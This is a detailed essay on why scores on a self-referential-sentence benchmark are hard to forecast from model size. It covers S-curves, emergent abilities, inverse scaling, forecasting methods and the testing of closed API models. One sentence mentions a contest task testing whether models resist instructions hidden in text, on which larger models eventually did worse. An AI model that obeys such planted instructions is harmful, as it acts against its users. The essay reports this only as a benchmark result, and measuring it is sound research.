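The choice of models matters as much as sampling error does.

| Curve | Scores at 7B and 70B | Further tenfold increases needed | Parameters at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all models | 52.9%, 55.3% | 15 | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| S-curve, Llama 2 chat models | 52.55%, 54.05% | 8.0 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| S-curve, all models | 52.9%, 55.3% | 5.6 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| S-curve, Llama 2 base models | 52.0%, 56.6% | 2.6 | 3 × 10¹³ |
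| S-curve, allowing for sampling error | 51%, 57% | 1.6 | 3 × 10¹² |

The base and chat versions of Llama 2 give answers that differ by a factor of about 200,000.

The forecasts are unstable because, near the floor of an S-curve, each tenfold increase multiplies the distance from 50% by a roughly constant factor, and small errors in the scores change that factor a lot. In the published averages, the distance grows from 2.9 to 5.3 points, a factor of 1.8. With scores of 51% and 57%, it grows from 1 to 7 points, a factor of 7. A one-point error is about a third of a 2.9-point distance, though it would hardly matter to a score of 80%. Lowering the 7B average alone by one point cuts the forecast from 5.6 tenfold increases to 3.3.

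The floor and the ceiling are assumptions too. If a surface cue raised every model's score by two points, making the floor 52%, the published averages would imply 3.0 tenfold increases. If a tenth of the items were too ambiguous for any model to get right, the curve would level off at 90% and never reach 91%.

### Sudden gains

Scores can also stay near chance as models grow and then rise abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper gives eight examples from five model families. On short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing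 on average, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

The closest precedent for the 2024 test is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 stayed at chance when given one worked example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

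GPT-3 had scored about 55% on the practice portion of Word in Context when shown several examples. According to Wei and colleagues, that score did not seem to come from scale, and it did not hold up on the official test set. So the small early signal was misleading, and there was no useful warning of the large gain that came later.

Wei and colleagues selected tasks that had shown sudden gains, so these examples show that such gains happen but not how often. They also list dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were no better than chance. A model that scores 50% might therefore be just below the threshold for a sudden gain or far from it.

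The number of parameters needed for improvement also varies between models. On parts of MMLU, the gain appeared at 280 billion parameters in DeepMind's Gopher but at 70 billion in its successor Chinchilla, which used a similar amount of training compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues, notes that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. Even with a correct forecast for the Llama 2 family, we would therefore not know what size a model from another family needs to be.

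### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden gains come from the way researchers score answers. They start from the observation that a model's average loss per token tends to fall smoothly with size, for example as

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is positive and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly. If an answer has k tokens and the model must get all of them right, its accuracy is about p^k.

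Suppose k is 5 and p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 in three successively larger models. Accuracy rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a breakthrough, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The smallest model already gets half the tokens right on average.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The jumps in score disappeared when they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer. When they still required a perfect answer but generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. A model that rarely succeeds can score zero on a short test because there are too few questions for a success to appear.

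"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. This suggests that the scoring rules may explain the apparent emergence, but the evidence would be weaker if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway. Better evidence is that the LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities assigned to the answers.

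The argument applies directly to the generation rule in the 2024 test. Under that rule, a model scores no points for raising the probability of the true ending until that ending becomes more probable than the false one.

The best reply comes from Du and colleagues, who tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, throughout training. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat and then began to rise at about the same point as accuracy, so the threshold did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. The Brier score did improve earlier, but because the models became less overconfident, not because they got better at choosing answers. It moved only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

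The same thing could happen with true and false statements. A model that always gives "True" a probability of 0.9 has an average Brier score of 0.82 by Du and colleagues' formula, where lower is better. If a larger model always gives "True" a probability of 0.5, the score improves to 0.5, but neither model distinguishes true statements from false ones. A continuous measure can therefore improve smoothly without any improvement in the ability being studied.

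Some tasks have a hard threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard kind of language model, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule would not remove that requirement. So not every threshold is an artefact of scoring, though this result is little evidence of how common hard thresholds are in ordinary language tasks.

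The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal activity during a single training run. The review's conclusion seems right, but the dispute matters less for forecasting than it might appear. If a jump comes from the scoring rule, a finer measure may give advance notice of it, but the published score will still jump and a forecast based on earlier published scores will miss it.

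### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when a model's loss is predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step at which predictability is lost. "Downstream" performance means performance on particular tasks rather than training loss. Across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how strongly each question's score rose with training compute.

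On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the listed answers. Correlations were weaker still when the score was accuracy, and the other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It will be right if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong answer, but wrong if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them. The probability of the correct answer is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

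Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to rise together as models grow, because a better model learns which kinds of answer are plausible. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the incorrect ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

This problem especially affects the 2024 test because each false ending is plausible. After "The number of words in this sentence is", a small model might give the correct ending, "nine", a probability of 0.03 and the false one, "eight", 0.04. A larger model that is better at predicting a number there might give them 0.10 and 0.15. The probability of the correct ending more than triples, but the larger model still gets the item wrong. To forecast its score, we would need to predict both probabilities for each item.

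### Scores that fall before they rise

Larger models do worse on some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) summarises those results as cases in which models used their extra capacity for misleading shortcuts, such as imitating an undesirable pattern in the text. It also presents tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to answer.

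*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven prize tasks, accuracy fell with size and then recovered in larger models. The suggested cause is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the intended one. On this account, the smallest models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the distractor task and choose the wrong answer, and the largest models do the intended task.

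A recovery is not guaranteed either. A task from a prize competition tested whether models would resist instructions hidden in text, and accuracy rose with model size and then fell. Both rising and falling trends can therefore reverse at larger sizes.

Accuracy on *I am a Strange Dataset* could easily follow a U-shape as models get larger, because every item contains a distractor task. A model that cannot count will guess, while a slightly better one that counts only the words in the unfinished sentence will choose the wrong answers and score below 50%.

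The published results give slight evidence of this on items about word location, such as "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The averages below are calculated from the paper's breakdown by tag, using the relative rule.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | Mixtral 8x7B | 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 41.5% | 41.7% | 44.4% | 48.1% | 64.8% |
| With examples | 42.6% | 39.8% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 63.0% |

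The smaller models scored well below 50%, the 70B models came close to it, and GPT-4 scored above it. This looks like the rising side of a U-shaped curve, although each model's score has a margin of error of about 13 points, and GPT-4's size is not public.

Without examples, the 70B models beat the 7B models by 6.7 points on these items, which make up about a quarter of the test. That accounts for about 1.8 points of the 4.4-point overall rise in the relative score. So part of the apparent improvement may come from larger models making one particular mistake less often, while still doing no better than guessing on these items.

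On the prize tasks, adding a single worked example to the prompt turned every case of inverse scaling into a U-shaped or flat trend. On the location items, however, the 7B models were hardly better with the six worked examples than without them.

### Looking for progress below the floor

A forecaster can try to measure improvements that accuracy does not show. The simplest way is Miller's method, which scores each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For the 2024 test, a better measure would be the difference between the log-probabilities of the true and false endings, because it also accounts for the false ending, whose probability makes accuracy hard to predict. A steady rise in this difference, averaged over items, would be more informative than a two-point rise in accuracy.

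A continuous measure still would not tell us when, or at what model size, accuracy will jump. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would jump. Continuous measures can also rank weak models badly. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compared seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines. Ranking the models by their loss on reference solutions matched their true order no better than a random ranking would.

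#### Repeated sampling

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes PassUntil, a method in which the model attempts each problem until it has answered correctly r times. If that takes K attempts, its estimated success rate is r/K. With up to 100,000 attempts, PassUntil can detect a success rate of one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

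They assume that the loss on every token of the answer falls with size at the same rate, which implies that

success rate ≈ e^(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are positive. A plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log N is then a straight line, which is easy to extend. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict how well the largest would write code. The prediction was off by only 0.05%. On some other tasks, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, so the method does not always work even when it can detect the early successes.

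More importantly, the method does not apply to two-choice tests. A model that guesses is right half the time, so it will nearly always answer correctly within a few attempts. Hu and colleagues limit the method to tasks on which guessing scores zero. Asking models to write their own ending to each sentence would lower the chance level, but not to zero, because the number of plausible word counts is limited.

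#### Loss thresholds

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared their training loss with their scores on twelve tests. Scores on eight tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and two versions of a mathematics test), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

If η is the threshold for a task and the training data are fixed, the standard formula for loss gives the size at which scores should start to rise:

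N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α describe how quickly loss falls with size. The value of 2.2 applies only to these four tests and this training text. η is unknown until at least one model has crossed it, so the formula can't be used when every score is near 50%. It can help a developer who has seen one model pass the threshold and wants to predict when a related model will. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may not reveal any new thresholds.

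#### Fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that a small amount of extra training on a task can let weaker models score above chance on it. They varied the amount of extra training data and fitted a curve to predict when models would start to score above chance without any extra training. They tested this on four benchmarks and in some cases predicted correctly whether models with up to four times the training compute would score above chance.

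Four times the compute is much less than even the most optimistic forecast above requires. That forecast is for a model 40 times the size of Llama 2 70B, which would also take 40 times the compute if the number of training tokens stayed the same. The method also needs training examples, which are slow to write.

#### Hints

The newest and most promising method, from Van Adrichem and colleagues, is to make a test easier by degrees. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the solution with random words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Weak models that score near zero without help can score well above zero with some help, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases. The researchers fit one curve relating scores to both model size and amount of help, then use it to predict how a larger model would score without help.

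They tried this on Delphi, a family of models built to study scale, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

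Fitting a curve to scores near the floor can produce badly wrong forecasts. In one of its failures, the ordinary method used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition, but the model scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

Random variation between training runs still affected the predictions. The average error on the Delphi models was 3.3 points with several training runs at most sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original runs.

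Nobody appears to have tried hints on self-referential sentences. The tests in the study had floors near zero, while a two-choice test has a floor of 50%, which leaves less room for scores to rise. The method could still work in principle, because the fitted curve includes a floor that could be set to 50%. A hint for the word-counting item could number the first few words of the completed sentence. Writing 200 worked solutions would be much easier than writing thousands of new items.

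### How often forecasts succeed

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

The 39% measures how often scores followed a simple curve as training loss fell, which is not quite a success rate for forecasts. It comes from one collection of tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could raise it. Even so, it means we shouldn't assume a smooth trend on a new task.

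Small changes in the set-up can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three of them showed different trends in each. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in the other, where questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared with a wider range. The 2024 test covers a single tenfold range of sizes, which could also be too narrow to show a trend.

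Later work is more encouraging about controlled comparisons. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that training loss tracks ability as long as the training data stay the same, even when the model's design or tokenizer changes. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which accuracy followed a simple function of training compute under controlled conditions. But both describe predictions of downstream performance as generally much less reliable than predictions of loss.

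More flexible curves also help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for ordinary S-curves. These errors are small for most purposes, but if they are in percentage points of accuracy, the S-curves' average error is larger than the 2.4-point rise in the 2024 test.

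In the 2024 scores, the two smaller Llama 2 base models averaged 52.0% at 7B and 54.25% at 13B. A straight line through those two scores predicts 60.4% at 70B, and an S-curve predicts 72.6%. The 70B model actually averaged 56.6%, so the more realistic S-curve missed by 16 points, even though 70B is less than ten times 13B.

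## Comparing models available only through an API

GPT-4 outscored every open-weight model on *I am a Strange Dataset*, but its score can't be plotted against model size because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. GPT-4 could also be scored on only part of the test. Outsiders could query it only through an API, the interface through which a program sends text to a hosted model and receives its output, and that output lacked some of the information the scoring rules need.

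### What the interfaces returned

Thrush and colleagues collected the closed models' scores on 7 January 2024. Anthropic's API for Claude 2 returned text without log-probabilities, so Claude 2 has only a written-reasoning score. That score, 52.75 ± 4, is compatible with guessing.

OpenAI's API also returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. This was enough to compare "True" with "False", so GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo have scores under the true/false and relative rules. The relative rule requires both log-probabilities, but the true/false rule works with only one of the words in the list, because a listed token is always more probable than an unlisted one.

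The generation rule needs the probability of a whole ending, which may have several tokens. For an ending with tokens t₁ to tₖ, the log-probability is

log P(t₁ | beginning) + log P(t₂ | beginning, t₁) + … + log P(tₖ | beginning, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Every one of those tokens would have to be among the five most probable at its step, but many of the endings are odd. After "The penultimate word in this sentence is", a second "is" could easily rank below fifth. The tester would then know only that it was less probable than the fifth token. This is why neither OpenAI model has a generation score.

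In 2026, most commercial providers still did not expose full log-probabilities (Nikolić, 2026, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*). An API can also return different information for different models from the same company, so a tester should check the documentation for the exact model.

Repeated sampling is a partial substitute. If a tester asks the same question 100 times with random sampling turned on, the share of "True" answers estimates the probability of "True" with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Testing 400 statements this way takes 40,000 queries per prompt. Repeated sampling would rarely help with the generation rule, because a model might never write either ending in 100 attempts.

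### Why GPT-4 is not the next point

On the four probability-based measures available for all these models, GPT-4 averaged 62.5%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 55.9% and the two 70B models 55.5%. (These averages and the size calculations below are based on the published scores and are not in the paper.) Attributing GPT-4's seven-point lead over the 70B models to size assumes that it has more than 70 billion parameters and that no other difference contributed. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data or how much later training it received, and a 70B model with better data might have scored just as well.

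A reader could instead estimate GPT-4's size from the curve. Fitting the earlier S-curve to the 7B and 70B averages on these four measures puts GPT-4's score of 62.5% at 1.7 trillion parameters. The same method gives 190 billion parameters with the Llama 2 base models alone and 8.6 trillion with the Llama 2 chat models alone. In all three cases, GPT-4 would lie exactly on the curve and appear to confirm the trend, but only because its size was calculated from that curve.

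### Estimating undisclosed sizes

#### Benchmark scores

In 2021 Leo Gao, of the research group EleutherAI, tried to estimate the sizes of four models that OpenAI sold as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had reported test scores for models of known size, so Gao ran the same tests through the API and looked for matches. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, Davinci scored 78.1%, close to the 78.9% reported for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Curie scored 68.5%, close to the 67.4% reported for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Gao matched Ada and Babbage to 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and described the evidence as suggestive but not ironclad.

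This was a favourable case because the API models and the reference models came from the same developer and probably had similar training. The conclusion still assumed that OpenAI was selling the sizes listed in its paper. Davinci scored 74.8% on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, which fell between the scores of the 13B and 175B models. That score is also consistent with a model of 100 billion parameters.

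The method fails when comparing models from different generations. Bojie Li compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for 30 open-weight models. For models of the same size, scores rose by about two points a month. A small recent model would therefore look like a much larger old one.

#### Price and speed

Larger models usually cost more to run and produce text more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) used cost and speed to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, an eighth as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI warned that the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

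This method uses no test scores, so it avoids the most obvious circularity. Some circularity remains because a company can charge more for a better model whatever its size. Outsiders also have to guess the company's profit margin, its hardware and how many requests it processes together.

#### Facts and memorised texts

Li designed his test of obscure facts to estimate the sizes of closed models. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size. Inverting that relation gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model used to fit the relation had 1.6 trillion parameters.

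The estimated parameter count also depends on how readily a model answers. Without extended reasoning, Li's estimate falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals, which score no points even if the model knows the answer. Scoring choices can matter as much. With an earlier version of the data, changing only whether the score for a difficulty level could fall below zero lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion.

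Nikolić estimates a model's size from how accurately it gives the next word in fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Nearly every model has seen these texts in training, and larger models give the next word more accurately. Nikolić fitted the relation between accuracy and size on 19 open-weight models that use their whole network for every token, and reports only a lower bound on the size of each closed model. He tested the method on 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size. All 16 bounds were valid, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

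| Model | Price and speed | Factual recall (90% interval) | Memorised texts (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 250 billion† (77–790 billion) | 9 billion |
| GPT-4 | 1.6 trillion† | 620 billion† (0.2–2 trillion) | none |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 390 billion† (0.1–1.3 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |

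† Calculated from the source's published ratio or scores; the source does not state this size.

The methods are far too imprecise to place a model on a size plot, though they don't strictly contradict one another, because a lower bound of 111 billion parameters is compatible with 2.2 trillion. GPT-3.5 Turbo could have fewer parameters than Llama 2 13B or several times as many as Llama 2 70B. Its score of 55.9% would be remarkable at 9 billion parameters but not at 250 billion.

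Estimating a model's size from its recall of facts or memorised texts is less circular than estimating it from self-reference scores. However, longer training or better data could improve both recall and counting without any increase in size. A plot of self-reference scores against these estimates would therefore mostly compare one kind of test score with another, and "factual recall" would be a more accurate label for the horizontal axis than "parameters".

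### Changes behind a model's name

An API provider can later attach the same model name to a different model. The 2024 scores came from endpoints called "gpt-4", "gpt-3.5-turbo" and "claude-2", none of which includes a version date, but Thrush and colleagues reported the day they collected the scores, which narrows down the version.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites, so the June version may have changed its usual answer rather than lost an ability. A similar change could move GPT-4's true/false score on self-referential sentences by several points, and a tester who knew only the name "gpt-4" would not know why.

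Many providers therefore offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed. In an August 2026 comparison of open and closed models, the research firm SemiAnalysis used these versions of the closed models.

Pinning doesn't prevent a provider from withdrawing a model. OpenAI shut down Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci in January 2024, so nobody can repeat Gao's comparison. Anthropic retired Claude 2 in July 2025. If a tester saved only a retired model's average score, no one can recover its answers to individual items or try a better scoring rule. The open-weight models from the 2024 test remain testable as long as someone keeps the files.

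When a company hosts an open-weight model, the version it serves can also differ from the one it names. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a statistical test to check whether hosted versions of Meta's Llama models gave the same distribution of answers as the weights Meta had released, based on about ten answers to each prompt from both sources. According to Li, 11 of the 31 hosted versions differed. The difference need not be deliberate or harmful. For example, a host might store the parameters in fewer bits to save memory.

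Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Li also cites work in which tests based on output text largely failed to detect models stored in fewer bits. And the tester sees very little of the system. The auditor in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) has no access to the weights, the tokenizer files, any hidden prompts, the provider's logs or the rules that route requests to models.

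### Hidden reasoning and tools

A closed system may also do more than run a language model once. It may write reasoning that the user never sees, search the web or run code. Any of these could greatly change a self-reference score. One line of Python can count the words in "The number of words in this sentence is nine", so a system with a code tool could get such items right even if the language model inside it couldn't count.

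Across Li's 30 comparisons, extra reasoning changed factual accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. Nikolić excluded models whose reasoning he could not turn off, including Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series, because invisible reasoning could inflate their accuracy at predicting the next word. Comparing language models by their probabilities would require the same exclusion, but a test of what the best available system can do should include these models and report them separately.

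Turning off random sampling does not guarantee repeatable answers. Thrush and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for every model, so each model should always choose its most probable next token. Li notes that even then, many providers don't guarantee identical output, partly because of how they group requests. Running the closed models two or three times would show whether this matters for a given test. If 10 of the 400 verdicts change between runs, the score could move by up to 2.5 points, about as much as the rise from 7B to 70B.

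### Sending test items to a provider

The encryption on *I am a Strange Dataset* stops scrapers from collecting the items, but a tester has to decrypt them before sending them to an API. To get the 2024 scores, Thrush and colleagues had to send all 400 statements to OpenAI and Anthropic in readable form. Each company's terms at the time determine what it may do with such text, but outsiders usually can't check what it did.

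Testing a model through an API can leave a copy of the test statements with the developer. Training on that copy couldn't have affected the 2024 scores, because those models had already finished training, but it could affect later models from the same companies. Although the statements don't come with answers, a person or a stronger model could label most of them quickly. If successive versions of GPT score higher on the same 200 pairs, exposure to the statements is one possible explanation. Running an open-weight model on the tester's own computer leaves no copy with the developer.

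Even an unpublished test could give later closed models an advantage, because testers have to send its items to the models' owners. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The larger gap on private benchmarks may come from closed models' owners having received the items, or from developers of open models tuning them more heavily to public tests.

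A tester can reduce the risk that a model has already seen the test items by holding some back and sending them only once, for the final comparison. With only 200 pairs in total, though, the held-back subset would give a much wider margin of error. Writing a few dozen new pairs for each round of testing would be better, since a large drop in accuracy from the old items to equally difficult new ones would suggest that a model had seen the old ones.

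### What a closed model's score can establish

Closed models are still worth including. GPT-4's scores showed that, by 7 January 2024, at least one publicly available system could do better than guessing on this test, and we don't need to know its size to conclude that. Results from the open-weight models alone might have suggested that language models of the time could not do the task at all, or that the items were defective.

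An API model's score is best understood as a minimum for what models could do at the time, because a better prompt might have raised it and a company may have had a stronger unreleased model. To show progress over time, a tester can plot the best score so far against release date, separately from the trend with model size.

The choice between open and closed models is now easier than it was in 2024. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

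These are lags in general ability, and nobody appears to have measured the lag on self-reference. Still, a tester who uses only open-weight models probably gives up less than a year of progress, and in return gets known model sizes, full log-probabilities, a generation score and weights that do not change.

Some models of known size are also far larger than 70 billion parameters, where the 2024 trend stopped. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). That is 40 times as many as Llama 2 70B has. If Kimi K3 matched people on self-referential sentences, that would show that an open model of its size can do the task, but not that the task requires so many parameters, because Kimi K3 was also trained more recently and on different data.

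Models this large share some of the problems of closed ones. At half precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so Kimi K3 would need about 5.6 terabytes of memory. Most testers would have to use a hosted copy and check whether it matched the released weights.

For a claim about size, the sensible design is to fit the trend only to open-weight models and report closed models separately by date.

### What to report

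- Give the full model name, including any version date, the company that hosted it and the dates of the first and last queries.
- State whether the API returned log-probabilities, for how many tokens, and what you did when a needed token was missing.
- Average only the measures that every model in the comparison has.
- Record the temperature, the reasoning setting, any tools and the number of tokens the provider reports, and say which of these you could not control.
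- Mark each size as published, estimated or unknown. Give the method and interval for any estimate, and leave estimated sizes out of the trend.
- Save every answer with its item and time, in case the provider withdraws the model.
- Repeat a small set of items at the end of testing to check whether the model's behaviour has changed.
- For an open-weight model, say whether you ran it yourself and at what precision. If a company hosted it, compare a sample of its answers with those from the released weights.
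- List which items you sent to which companies and under what data terms.

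## Checking the trend on other tests of self-reference

Nobody appears to have published scores on *I am a Strange Dataset* for any model released in 2025 or 2026. Arčon and colleagues, in February 2026, still cite only the original results. We don't know how current models do on the test, or whether the trend would hold across a wider range of model sizes. The other evidence comes from tests of grammar and counting, skills that many items in the 2024 dataset require, and from tests in which models predict or describe themselves.

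### Grammar and counting in 2026

Arčon and colleagues turned a database of 192 grammatical features in 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions, such as whether adjectives come before nouns in a given language. GPT-4o scored highest, at 36.7%. Every model did better than random guessing, but none did better than always choosing the most common answer. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this recent paper doesn't show what the best models of 2026 can do.

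The questions also mostly test recall. Accuracy was higher for languages with a larger presence online, and the size of a language's Wikipedia was one of the better predictors. A model could fail questions about adjectives in a rare language and still correctly label "This sentence has a verb" as true. Arčon and colleagues describe another test, covering 101 languages, on which larger models consistently did better at preferring grammatical sentences, which is some evidence that one of the skills needed for the 2024 items improves with size.

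*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tests counting more directly. Dai and Fan gave more than 100 model variants a list of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They lengthened the list until the model could no longer answer reliably. Models typically counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly. Past its limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered with a round number such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 items and then kept answering 60.

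"The number of words in this sentence is nine" is well within Gemma's counting limit. But several models' limits changed with the repeated letter or the separator, so a model that can count 26 identical letters may not be able to count nine different words. GPT-5.4 mini also made more counting errors when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question at the same time than when the prompt contained irrelevant code of the same length. A self-referential item combines tasks too, because the model has to work out what the completed sentence is, count its words and compare the total with the claim.

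If models count words in the same way, scores on the word-count items might not rise smoothly. A model with a limit of seven words would guess on a nine-word sentence, while one with a limit of twelve would get it right. Newer models often had higher limits, but Dai and Fan did not isolate the effect of size. Reasoning often used several times as many tokens for little or no gain.

### Predicting a model's own answers

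*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) seems at first to provide the best counterexample to a size trend. It tested 15 models on three kinds of prediction about their own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model by the paper's measure, averaged 50%, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%. The paper gives 50% as the score for guessing on every task, so Gemini appears to have been guessing.

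Gemini scored 71% on ranking questions by difficulty and 32% on predicting whether it would refuse a request. For the average to be 50%, it must have scored about 47% on the third task, predicting its own word associations. The average was 50% because a high score and a low score happened to cancel out, not because Gemini scored near 50% on every task.

In the refusal task, a model predicts whether it will answer each of about 1,000 questions, some on topics such as crime. It receives the question in a separate session, and in a third it judges whether its reply answered the question. Random guessing would nearly always score within about three points of 50%, so Gemini's score of 32% isn't bad luck. Either its predictions were systematically wrong or many of its replies were in the wrong format, which counted as errors. For nearly all the models, most mistakes came from requests that the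 model expected to refuse but then answered.

A coin flip is also a weak baseline for this task. A model that answers 90% of the questions could score 90% by always predicting that it will answer. If the correct response is "yes" on a share b of the items and a model says "yes" at a rate q regardless of the item, its expected score is

qb + (1 − q)(1 − b)

This equals 50% for every q only when b is 50%.

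The association task has the same problem. The model lists five words it associates with a target word, then in a separate session predicts which of several words were on its list. Most weren't, but the models said "yes" too often. If one option in five was on the list, always saying "no" would score 80% and always saying "yes" would score 20%. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 63%, which may be worse than always saying "no".

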